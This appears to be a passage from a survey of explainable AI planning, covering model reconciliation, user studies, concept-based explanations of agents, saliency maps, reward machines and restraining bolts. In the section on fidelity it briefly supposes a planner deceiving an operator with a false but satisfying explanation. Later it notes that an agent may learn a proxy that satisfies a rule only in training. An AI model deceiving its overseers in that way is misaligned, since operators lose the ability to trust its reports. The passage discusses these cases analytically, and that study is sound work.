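Completeness concerns what the person thinks of the plan after the explanation, and brevity concerns how many changes they have to take in. Fidelity and usefulness matter at least as much. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what it is meant to explain. Usefulness is how much the explanation helps the person do what they need to do, such as approve a plan, predict the system's next action or find a fault.

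Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it claims to describe. A robot might report, "I went round because rubble blocks the corridor." If its camera mistook a shadow for rubble, the statement is false about the building but accurate about the robot's map. If there is rubble but the robot was repeating a stored route, the statement is accurate about the building and the map but not about how the robot chose its route. One can test whether the rubble affected that choice by deleting it from the map and seeing whether the robot switches to the corridor.

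In model reconciliation, explanations are faithful because every change must agree with the robot's model. This rule guarantees accuracy only about that model, which may be wrong about the world. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that without the rule, a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model. For example, it could falsely tell the operator that the corridor is flooded, and the operator would be as satisfied as if it had told the truth.

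Each pair of these properties can come apart:

- Fidelity and completeness: the false story about a flooded corridor is complete, while the true statement that the storeroom door is jammed is not.
- Fidelity and brevity: the flood story is also as short as the truth, and a full list of the robot's facts is accurate but long.
- Completeness and brevity: "the storeroom door is jammed" is as short as "rubble blocks the corridor", but the route costing 7 still looks better afterwards.
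- Fidelity and usefulness: suppose the robot could force its way through the rubble at a cost of 40. "Blocked" is then not quite accurate, but the operator still reaches the right verdict on the route.
- Completeness and usefulness: an operator who wants to send a stretcher team after the robot needs to know how wide the detour is. A complete explanation of the robot's choice may leave this out.
- Brevity and usefulness: if the same operator is about to send someone to the storeroom, all three facts are more useful than the shortest sufficient explanation.

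Researchers using model reconciliation can calculate an explanation's completeness and brevity from the two models. Its usefulness depends on the person's task, which the models may not describe, so researchers have to measure usefulness by testing the explanation with people.

### How people explain and judge plans

In a follow-up, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019) ran two studies based on the damaged-building example. In one, 22 participants played the robot. Each saw the true map with a planned route, next to a teammate's faulty map. For each of 12 routes, they had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available.

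The researchers expected participants to give minimally complete explanations, which leave out irrelevant differences. The 12 participants who received no instruction about length mostly marked every difference, while the ten told to use as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can write such explanations, but they don't seem to aim for them when the full list is short and easy to give. Some participants also added costs and comparisons with other routes, which a list of map changes doesn't contain. Because the instructions told participants to mark up the map, we can't tell from the study whether people would have chosen to explain this way on their own.

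In the other study, 27 participants played the operator. They saw the robot's route on a map that might be wrong and had to decide whether the route was the best one or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. The explanations were minimally complete, full lists of differences, or partial, and some of the partial ones showed only that the route would work.

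Participants who asked for an explanation were mostly right, whichever kind they received, and most agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the right answer after a complete explanation was always that the route was the best one, so participants who simply trusted the robot would also have been right. The partial explanations were a better test because on some maps they left open whether the route was the best, and participants did well there too. But the figures cover only participants who chose to ask, and the study doesn't compare them with people who judged the same routes without help.

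The pattern of requests fits the theory less well. According to model reconciliation, people should ask for an explanation when the robot's route is not the best on their own map, but about 40% of the time they didn't. They also asked in about a third of the cases where the route was the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the limits of human inference. Participants had trouble finding the best route even on these small maps, which casts doubt on the assumption that people plan as well as the robot. The researchers also supplied the faulty maps themselves, so they didn't have to find out what people believed.

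### Satisfaction compared with performance

It is easy to ask people whether an explanation helped them, and many evaluations do little else. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether the answers reliably indicate how useful an explanation is. They recruited people online to solve chess puzzles about forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

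During up to ten practice puzzles, participants who made a wrong move saw the move the system recommended. One group saw only this move. Another also saw a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The last group also saw an "actionable" explanation, which they could use again, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All participants then attempted five test puzzles without help.

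The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so fewer moves and less time both raised it. On the test puzzles, the actionable group averaged 0.129 and the placebic group 0.102, a statistically significant difference. For a puzzle that takes two correct moves, those scores correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds. In the survey afterwards, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how well they thought the system had explained its moves.

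Participants therefore learned more from the better explanations without rating them any higher, which is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. But finding no significant difference among 96 respondents doesn't prove that the groups were equally satisfied, and two of the researchers' other predictions failed. Placebic explanations did not make people more satisfied than no explanation, although the paper's abstract presents this effect as demonstrated. The actionable group also did not do significantly better on the test than the group without explanations, which averaged 0.110.

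The study has other weaknesses. Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, which reduced 371 test attempts to 208. Those came from only 70 people, so many are not independent of each other. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, and nobody checked whether they matched the chess program's reasons for recommending a move. A fork, for example, is a good reason to make a move but may not be why the program recommended it. The study therefore measured only how useful the explanations were to learners.

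### Letting people ask their own questions

In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the explanations would cover. ASQ-IT, a system for exploring the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning, lets users choose what to look into. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) used it with an agent that drives a simulated car on a four-lane motorway.

A user of ASQ-IT might want to see what the car does when it starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends up in lane 4. They select these conditions from drop-down menus, and ASQ-IT turns the selection into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how facts change over time. For example, *F behind* means the car is behind another at some point, *G lane-1* means it stays in lane 1 throughout, and *lane-1 U behind* means it stays in lane 1 until it is behind another car. The system then searches a library of recorded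 driving and shows clips that satisfy the formula. It therefore takes a question in symbols and returns what this report calls a raw signal.

An expert has to define each symbol beforehand, for instance by specifying which screen positions count as lane 1. In pilot studies with a game in which a frog crosses a road, Amitai and colleagues had first let people type questions freely. Many of these questions, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too ambiguous for a formal search.

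To test whether laypeople could understand the menus, they recruited 40 people online and excluded two who finished unusually fast. The rest answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match queries with clips or descriptions. Participants did better than the 25% expected from guessing on every question, and about 90% of them were right on four of the six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding conditions that applied to the whole clip. This shows that people can learn to read such queries in about half an hour, but not that the queries help them understand the agent.

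A smaller study addressed that question with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. The researchers built a faulty agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Participants watched two clips and suggested what might trigger the change. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while the other five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a program that selects moments it rates as important.

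Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. One ASQ-IT user asked for clips with the car in lane 2 and above another car, then for clips that met only one of these conditions, and concluded that both were necessary. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't test their ideas this way, and three of them gave up the correct answer for a vaguer one.

These results are only suggestive because the study had so few participants, a limitation Amitai and colleagues acknowledge. The groups also started from different positions. On a scale from 0 to 3, the HIGHLIGHTS group's average score fell from 2.0 for initial guesses to 1.4 for final answers, while the ASQ-IT group's rose from 1.0 to 1.9. The scoring may exaggerate the change, because participants could earn 2 points at the start by including the right trigger among several guesses, but had to commit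 to one at the end. One of the researchers sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have affected how they worked. Amitai and colleagues also note that they tested the benefits on only one task, with people who knew some computer science.

The clips accurately record what the agent did, so a user who draws the wrong conclusion can go back and check it. But they don't include an explanation of why the agent acted as it did, and users can't use the library to answer questions about situations that weren't recorded.

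## Explaining a system that does not reason in symbols

A robot that plans with a symbolic model can explain itself by passing on facts from that model, but a neural network or a game simulator contains no such facts. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues derive such facts by experimenting on the agent's model. Their system tries an action in many situations, records which of the user's concepts were true whenever the action worked, and builds just enough of a symbolic model to answer one question. Kambhampati and colleagues use the method as a case study of how a system could explain itself through a symbolic interface.

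### From a question to a missing precondition

Users first name the concepts they think matter in the task, such as *on-ladder*, *holding-key* or *skull-on-left*. The system trains a classifier for each concept, using example states where the concept is true and others where it is false. It also adds the negation of every concept to the list.

The user then looks at the agent's plan and proposes a foil. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, the foil replaces the jump over the skull with a step to the left. The system runs the foil in the agent's model. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, the agent could switch to it. The foil fails if one of its actions fails, or if every action works but it never reaches the goal. Here it fails at *move-left*, so some precondition of *move-left* must have been false beside the skull.

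Any concept that was false at that moment is a candidate. Suppose there are five: *skull-not-on-left*, *not-on-lowest-platform*, *holding-key*, *on-ladder* and *on-rope*. The system samples nearby states by starting from a state in the plan or the foil and taking a random walk of limited length. Wherever *move-left* works, all its preconditions must be true, so the system can eliminate any candidate that is false there. In this made-up run, two successes are enough:

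| State where *move-left* worked | Candidates eliminated | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Upper platform, no key, no skull nearby | *holding-key*, *on-ladder*, *on-rope* | *skull-not-on-left*, *not-on-lowest-platform* |
| Lowest platform, with the skull now behind the character | *not-on-lowest-platform* | *skull-not-on-left* |

The search ignores states where *move-left* fails, because a wall or some other obstacle might be the cause. The system then gives the user the surviving candidate as the reason for the failure. It names only one missing precondition, even if there are several, to keep the explanation selective. If no candidate survives, the user's concepts cannot explain the failure, and the system reports that it needs more concepts.

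### Why the model only has to be right nearby

In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati use the game Montezuma's Revenge to show why the choice of samples matters. The character can survive meeting a skull if he has a sword, so across the whole game the precondition of *move-left* is that there is no skull next to him *or* he has a sword. He can't get a sword in the first room, so the precondition there is only that no skull is next to him.

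If the samples came from the whole game, a single state in which he walked into a skull with a sword would eliminate *skull-not-on-left*. The system would then need a compound concept containing "or". It can evaluate these compounds with the classifiers it already has, without asking the user for anything, but ten concepts and their negations allow 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 of them. Sampling only near the plan and the foil avoids most of this work and gives the user a simpler answer, though that answer may not hold in a later room.

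Sreedharan and colleagues call a model of this kind a local symbolic approximation. Let *Ŝ* be the set of states in the chosen region, *C*(*s*) the set of user concepts that are true in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*) the state that the agent's model produces when the agent takes action *a* in *s*. A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation if, for every state *s* in *Ŝ* and every action *a*, it has a matching action *a′* such that

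*a′*(*C*(*s*)) = *C*(*T*(*s*, *a*)), and

cost of *a′* in *C*(*s*) = cost of *a* in *s*.

The first line requires that describing the state in the user's concepts and then applying the symbolic action give the same result as applying the real action and then describing the outcome in those concepts. If the real action fails, the symbolic one must fail too. The symbolic goal must also consist of the concepts that are true in every goal state in the region.

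For a finite set of states and actions, Sreedharan and colleagues prove that such a model always exists. But their proof gives every state its own concept, which would be useless to a person. The concepts that users supply may not be enough to build one. For example, if a jump succeeds from one spot and fails from another a few pixels away, and no concept distinguishes the two spots, no symbolic action can match both outcomes. However, the system does not build the complete model, because it needs only one precondition or a few facts about costs to reject a foil.

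### When the foil works but costs too much

The user's second foil, attacking the skull, works but has a far higher cost than the agent's whole plan. The system could list the exact cost of every step, but the user still wouldn't know why the attack's cost is so high.

Instead, the system looks for a lower limit on the cost that depends on as few concepts as possible. Sreedharan and colleagues call this an abstract cost function:

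*C*ₐᵦₛ({*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ}, *a*) = the lowest cost of *a* in any state where *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ are all true.

Suppose that attacking empty air on the lowest platform costs 1. Then *on-lowest-platform* implies only that an attack costs at least 1, which is no help. With *skull-on-left*, the lowest attack cost in the samples is 500, so the explanation is that attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull on the left.

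For longer foils, the search goes through the actions one by one. From the concepts that are true at each step, it picks the one that guarantees the highest cost. If the guaranteed costs add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, the search stops. If not, it starts again with up to two concepts per step, then three, and so on. The search is greedy, so it may miss a shorter explanation.

The estimate "at least 500" also depends on the samples. With too few, the system may miss the states where attacking a skull has the lowest cost and so overstate the minimum, just as it may keep a false precondition among the candidates.

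### How much a handful of samples can prove

A concept may remain after elimination only because it is nearly always true. The system therefore attaches a probability to each explanation and can withhold any whose probability falls below a chosen threshold.

The calculation is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Assume that the classifiers never make mistakes, that concepts occur independently of each other, and that each candidate starts with a probability of 0.5 of being a precondition. Let *f* be the fraction of all sampled states in which the concept is true, and suppose it was true in all *n* states where the action worked. A real precondition would certainly produce this pattern. An irrelevant concept should be true in successful states about as often as in any others, so it would produce the pattern with probability *fⁿ*. Bayes' rule then gives

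probability that the concept is a precondition = 1 / (1 + *fⁿ*).

A concept true in half of all states reaches 1/(1 + 0.5⁵), or about 0.97, after only five successes. One true in 99% of states reaches only about 0.73 after 100 successes, because an irrelevant concept that common would be true in all 100 more than a third of the time.

This explains the paper's weakest result, a probability of 0.511 for one of the foils in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The missing precondition was true almost everywhere, so finding it in the successful states was weak evidence. The rarest concept in the game was true in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negation was true in 99.95%. By the simplified formula, such a negation would need about 88 successes to reach a probability of 0.511.

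The skull explanation was hardly more certain. The appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three foils in the first room, one of which is walking into the skull. This average is inconsistent with 0.511 being the lowest value, but both figures are close to one half. A fourth foil, in a later room, reached 0.860.

The system still chose the right precondition in all four cases, because the samples had eliminated every other candidate. It calculates each candidate's probability separately, so eliminating the others does not raise the score of the one that remains. This is a sensible precaution, since the true precondition might not be on the user's list. But with a threshold of 0.9, the system would have withheld all four correct explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues leave the threshold to the people responsible for the system, and suggest basing it on how much harm a wrong explanation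 would do.

Real classifiers make mistakes, and with strict elimination one mistake can remove the right answer. This happened in some early runs on Montezuma's Revenge, where the search ended with no candidates. The full method therefore lowers a candidate's probability when the classifier does not detect it in a successful state, and drops the candidate only when its probability falls below 0.01. Suppose a classifier misses a concept 2% of the time but never gives a false alarm. If the concept has reached 0.97 in the example above, its probability falls to about 0.56 after one non-detection, to 0.05 after two, and below the cut-off after three.

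The system treats costs similarly. If attacks cost 500 or more in only a tenth of samples, a single sample with such a cost beside a skull raises the probability of the rule from 0.5 to about 0.91.

### Tests on two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge and on modified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, each push carries ten times the usual penalty unless the player has first stepped on a switch. In another, pushing from certain pink cells carries a higher penalty.

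For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers chose ten concepts for each of two rooms. The classifiers read the console's memory and averaged 99.72% accuracy. For Sokoban, students who had tried the game suggested the concepts, and the researchers used 18 for the switch version and 32 for the pink-cell version. The Sokoban classifiers were neural networks that read images of the game, and they averaged 99.46% accuracy on the switch version and 99.34% on the pink-cell version. The search found the correct precondition or cost rule every time, with average probabilities above 0.99 for the cost rules.

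These accuracy figures are less reassuring for rare concepts. A third of the examples in the Montezuma test sets were positive, but some concepts hardly ever occur in play. If a concept is true in 0.05% of states, and 0.3% of the states without it set off a false alarm, false alarms would outnumber real cases by six to one. Scripts generated the examples, including about 600 positive ones for most of the Montezuma concepts. Few users would label that many by hand, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with classifiers trained on a user's own examples.

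Sreedharan and colleagues partly checked the assumptions behind the confidence calculation. For the Sokoban switch game, they tested the assumption that irrelevant concepts are true equally often in successful states and elsewhere, and the largest difference was 0.018. The matching assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to 0.11. The experiments also assumed that concepts were independent of each other. The researchers did not test this because they could already see that many of the students' concepts described similar or identical things.

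### Which explanations users preferred

In the first user study, each student saw a plan, a foil and two explanations, and chose the more useful explanation. For failed foils, one explanation named the missing precondition, and the other showed only which action had failed and where. Of 20 participants, 19 chose the one with the precondition. They rated its completeness at about 3.5 out of 5, and the few who commented generally wanted to know more about the rules, such as which actions would have been possible.

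Another 20 students compared two explanations of cost, one that linked costs to concepts and one that listed the exact cost of each step. The main text reports that 16 preferred the explanation with concepts, but the appendix reports 14. The difference matters because 16 out of 20 would be very unlikely if the students were choosing at random, while 14 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

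The result for preconditions is clear but not very surprising, since the alternative gave no reason for the failure. The preference was weaker in the cost comparison, which was a better test because the list of exact costs was also informative.

### Saliency maps as the alternative

Researchers often use saliency maps to explain agents that learn from images. These maps are a kind of raw signal that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output.

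Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the method that Sreedharan and colleagues used for comparison. It blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the network's scores for the possible actions change. If *I* is the original picture, *I′* the picture with a blur at position (*i*, *j*), and π the list of scores, then the saliency of that position is

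*S*(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π(*I*) − π(*I′*)‖².

For example, if the blur changes the scores for three actions from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the saliency is ½ × (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. Repeating this across the screen gives a saliency map. The same procedure works for the network's estimate of future reward.

These maps can reveal things that are hard to see from behaviour alone. Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that regularly won the table-tennis game Pong with a shot its computer-controlled opponent couldn't return. They had assumed that the agent was luring the opponent out of position. The map showed that, while lining up the shot, the network responded almost entirely to its own paddle and not to the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

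Such conclusions go well beyond what the map shows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 90 papers that rested on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps light up around it, which suggests that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers mirrored the pattern of bricks, the map did not change to match, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well.

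A saliency map may also be a poor guide to the network itself. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal. But randomizing the output layer changed the maps produced by the original method of Greydanus and colleagues relatively little. Huber and colleagues also warn that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks. Saliency methods have continued to develop, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes their use with such agents as primarily exploratory.

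### The Sokoban race

Sreedharan and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by having students play the version of Sokoban in which pushing the box requires the switch to be on. They asked the students to finish within three minutes and offered bonuses for the fastest times. Whenever someone made an invalid move, the game restarted and an explanation appeared. One group read which precondition the move lacked. The other group saw a saliency map and was told that it marked what an AI agent would focus on in that state.

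The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who didn't confirm they had looked at the explanation. That left 23 people in the concept group and 25 in the saliency group.

| Explanation | Average time | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps). The difference in time probably exaggerates the typical benefit. The confidence interval for the saliency group was ±61.7 seconds, which implies that individual times had a standard deviation of about 150 seconds, more than the average. A few very slow players may therefore account for much of the gap. The difference in steps is smaller but less vulnerable to this problem.

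The highlighted area on the maps always included the switch, but players still had to work out why it mattered, whereas the other group effectively read the rule they had broken. So the study shows that stating a missing rule helps beginners learn a game faster than highlighting part of the screen. But it tested only one rule in one small puzzle, and, as in the preference studies, all the participants were students. Both groups had also learned five concepts and taken a quiz on them beforehand, so everyone in the concept group already knew the vocabulary.

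A saliency map is meant to show what affects a network's output, which in this study was its estimate of future reward. But the players wanted to know why their own push had failed, which depends on the rules of the game, not the network.

### The agent's model and the agent's reasons

Knowing why walking left would fail is different from knowing why the agent jumped. Sreedharan and Kambhampati borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Pat Langley between preference accounts, which explain why one course of action is better than another, and process accounts, which explain how the system arrived at its decision. *Bridging the Gap* provides preference accounts. Its explanation that walking into the skull would have failed could be true even if the agent, like a robot repeating a stored route, would have jumped at that spot with no skull there.

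The experiments reveal less about the agent's reasoning than the method's description suggests. The samples came from the games' simulators, and the researchers produced the foils, and the plans in Sokoban, by playing the games themselves. The search therefore recovered the rules of two games correctly, but it didn't explain any choice that a trained agent had made. Some agents learn a model that predicts the effects of their actions, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) uses such models to explain what agents do. Sampling from one would show what the agent's model predicts, including its errors. Many agents have no such model and map the screen directly to an action, so the method can only describe the simulator for them.

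Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its model. If it does not, a sensible explanation could make a badly reasoned choice look well founded, and they acknowledge that users might then trust the agent more than it deserves. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest changing the concept named in the explanation, like deleting the rubble from the search robot's map, to see whether the agent acts differently. They did not report trying this test.

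A preference account is still enough for some purposes. Someone working out a delivery plan with a machine mainly needs to know whether their suggestion would fail, and why. An engineer deciding whether an agent will behave safely in a new building, however, needs to know what its choices depend on.

The user's concepts are another source of error. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that explanations built from them could easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias. In the Sokoban switch game, the switch's cell turns from green to pink when the switch comes on. If a user believes that the colour matters and lists *cell-is-pink* but not *switch-is-on*, the concept survives elimination because the cell is pink in every state where a push succeeds. The confidence measure also counts each success as further evidence for it. The system would tell the user, with high confidence, that the push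 failed because the cell was not pink. That explanation would predict every push in the game correctly, but it would mislead anyone who tried to fix the problem by repainting the cell. Changing the colour without touching the switch would expose the mistake, but random walks through normal play never produce that state.

### Work since 2025

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that comes closer to what the agent itself does. A program searches for logical rules that fit examples of a trained agent's behaviour, using terms supplied by users. For example, a rule might be that the agent turns left whenever the lane to its left is free. The researchers measure fidelity by the activation rate, which is how well the rules for each action match what the agent really does. They tested the method on agents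 working alone, cooperating and competing.

The rules would change if the agent behaved differently, so they describe more than the simulator. But a rule can match an agent's behaviour without describing what the network computes. If the left lane is free exactly when a certain light is green, a rule about the lane and a rule about the light will fit equally well. Veronese and colleagues call their measures independent of the user. This is true of the scoring, but the vocabulary still depends on the user.

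*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead presents a method that erases a concept from a vision model's internal representation and checks whether the output changes. From many such tests, the method finds the smallest sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for the output. Unlike *Bridging the Gap*, it provides evidence about how the network reached its answer. It relies on removing one concept while disturbing the rest as little as possible, and so far it applies to single predictions about images. Extending it to models that generate text would probably require accounting for when each concept matters.

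*Bridging the Gap* requires users to propose a complete alternative plan, called a foil, but people often ask "why did you jump?" without saying what they expected. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) handles such questions for agents that reason explicitly with beliefs, desires and intentions. The explanation covers every alternative open to the agent at the relevant decision and includes any factor that counts against at least one of them. This is straightforward when the agent has an explicit tree of choices. For an opaque agent, one could try each available action as a foil, but that would miss alternatives whose benefits appear only after several steps.

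*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues presented in 2026, separates explanations of a sequence of decisions from explanations of the algorithm that produced it and of the environment the agent acts in. It points out that highlighting the features behind one action doesn't show how the action serves the agent's long-term goal. It also reports very little work that applies model reconciliation to reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Gap* describes its method as a special case of model reconciliation in which the person's model is empty. The method therefore gives the same answer to a player who has never seen a skull as to one who knows that skulls are deadly but overlooked this one.

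## Advice in symbols and how it changes a learned system

Advice carries information from the person to the system. The designers of a learned system have to decide which part of it a piece of advice should change, and that depends on the kind of advice.

### Four kinds of advice

Here are four things a person might tell an agent that is learning to play Montezuma's Revenge:

| Kind | Example | What it changes |
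|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Open the door." | What earns a reward |
| Constraint | "Never touch the skull." | Which ways of reaching the goal are acceptable |
| Preference | "Use the rope rather than the ladder." | How the agent ranks the acceptable ways |
| Fact | "The door won't open without the key." | What the agent expects its actions to do |

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task by its states, its actions, the probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and the reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for that step. A goal or a preference changes *r*. A constraint can change *r* by adding a penalty, or it can remove the forbidden actions. A fact corrects the agent's estimate of *p*. If the fact is true, it helps the agent find the best behaviour sooner but doesn't change which behaviour is best.

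This matters for similar-sounding sentences such as "Touching the skull is fatal" and "Never touch the skull." The first is a fact, and an agent that learns it may still sacrifice a life if that is the quickest way to score, which the second forbids. Many agents also have no model of the game that a fact could correct, so their designers turn facts into something else, such as an extra reward or a hint about which part of the screen matters.

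### A reward machine for the key and the door

The instruction "Take the key, then open the door, never touch the skull" combines a two-stage goal with a constraint. An ordinary reward function handles it badly, because reaching the door should earn a reward only if the agent has already taken the key. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines for instructions like this in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Its states record how far the agent has got with the task.

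The machine for this instruction needs three events. *Key* is true when the character reaches the key, *door* when the character reaches the door, and *skull* when the character touches the skull.

| Current state | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ (key not yet taken) | *skull* | failed | 0 |
| *u*₀ | *key*, not *skull* | *u*₁ | 0 |
| *u*₀ | anything else | *u*₀ | 0 |
| *u*₁ (key taken) | *skull* | failed | 0 |
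| *u*₁ | *door*, not *skull* | done | 1 |
| *u*₁ | anything else | *u*₁ | 0 |

If the character goes to the door, then the key, then the door again, the machine stays in *u*₀, moves to *u*₁ and ends in "done", with rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two visits to the door earn different rewards because the machine's state records whether the character has been to the key.

A later paper, *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), defines such a machine by its ordinary states *U*, its starting state *u*₀, its final states *F*, a function δᵤ that gives the next state, and a function δᵣ that gives the reward. Here *U* contains *u*₀ and *u*₁, and *F* contains "done" and "failed". The fifth row of the table means that δᵤ(*u*₁, {*door*}) = done and δᵣ(*u*₁, {*door*}) = 1. A labelling function takes each step of the game and returns the events that are true. This function grounds the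 symbols, and it could consist of classifiers like those in *Bridging the Gap*.

Somebody has to program a reward function anyway, so Toro Icarte and colleagues let the agent see how theirs is built and learn faster as a result. Their method extends Q-learning, a standard technique that estimates a value *q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state. The value is the total reward the agent can expect after that action, with later rewards counting for less. The extended method keeps a separate set of values for each state *u* of the machine. After every step in the game, it works out the reward *r* and the next state *u′* that the machine would have produced from each *u*, and moves

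*q*ᵤ(*s*, *a*) towards *r* + γ max *q*ᵤ′(*s′*, *a′*),

where γ is the discount on later rewards and the maximum is over the next action *a′*.

Suppose the agent observes only the character's position. If the character reaches the door before taking the key, the agent earns nothing. But the same step would have earned 1 from *u*₁, so the agent still improves its values for *u*₁. A single collision with the skull updates both sets of values. With γ = 0.9 and the door ten moves from the key, the value of taking the key eventually reaches 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, although nobody assigned a reward to it.

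In one experiment, agents learned four tasks in a grid representing an office, including carrying coffee without breaking any decorations. Over 30 runs, the method quickly learned the best solution to every task, while ordinary Q-learning had not found it by the end of training. Methods that learned each subgoal separately ended up with worse solutions, since the quickest way to a coffee machine may lead away from the office. The method also did best on two further sets of ten tasks. It is guaranteed to find the best behaviour eventually if it stores its values in a table, but not if a neural network estimates them. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested how fast agents learn from a correct reward machine, but didn't test whether other people could express what they want in this form.

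Translation also weakens the word "never", turning a rule without exceptions into a loss the agent can weigh against a faster route. In the machine above, touching the skull only forfeits the final reward. Suppose a safe route takes 30 steps, and a shortcut takes 20 steps but carries a 20% risk of touching the skull. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047 and the shortcut 0.8 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.108, so the agent should take the shortcut. If touching the skull also carried a 1-point penalty, and the danger came at the tenth step, the shortcut's value would fall to about 0.031 and the agent should take the safe route. A more valuable shortcut would require a larger penalty.

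Some instructions can't be written as a reward machine. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep the unlimited count needed for "climb up exactly as many ladders as you climb down" in a game with no limit on length.

### Restraining bolts

In the Star Wars films, a restraining bolt is a device that limits what a droid can do. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowed the name for a way of advising an agent that someone else has built. The adviser writes a formula in temporal logic, the kind of language ASQ-IT uses for its queries, and attaches a reward to it. For the key and the door, the formula could be

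*F*(*key* and *F door*) and *G*(not *skull*).

The formula requires the character to take the key at some point, to reach the door then or later, and to avoid the skull throughout. A program translates it into a finite-state machine much like the one above.

A bolt differs in that it keeps the adviser's concepts away from the agent. The bolt has its own sensors and evaluates the formula itself. It sends the agent only an extra reward and the machine's current state, which amounts to a stage number, so the agent never receives the facts *key*, *door* or *skull*. A bolt adds to the rewards the agent already had, whereas a reward machine replaces them. The agent can use a standard learning algorithm, so the adviser doesn't need to know how the agent works inside.

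This is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues argue for, because the person gives advice in symbols that the agent doesn't use. De Giacomo and colleagues demonstrated the method on Breakout, with a bolt that required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. They attached the same bolt to two agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot. Both learned to comply, the first in an hour and the second in five minutes on a slightly larger wall. The researchers chose the time limits so that training would always produce a compliant agent, so the experiments show that the method can work but don't measure how often it does.

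In another example, a robot serves guests at a party. The robot has the locations of the drinks, snacks and people, but it can't tell the guests apart. The bolt has each guest's identity and age, and requires the robot to serve everyone one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to do this in about a minute.

But the guests sat in fixed places. A robot that can't perceive age could satisfy the rule by learning which table must not get beer. If the guests swapped seats after training, it might serve beer to the child. A bolt is easy to attach because the agent doesn't need the adviser's concepts, but without them the agent may learn a substitute for the rule that works only in the training situation.

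### Stating a preference and choosing between behaviours

When people compare pairs of recorded behaviours instead of stating a preference, the system learns a score *R* for behaviours from their choices. It typically assumes that people choose behaviour A over behaviour B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*(A) − *R*(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, for example, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The system adjusts the scores to fit the choices and then trains the agent to earn a high score. Developers of large language models use a similar method when they ask people which of several answers is best.

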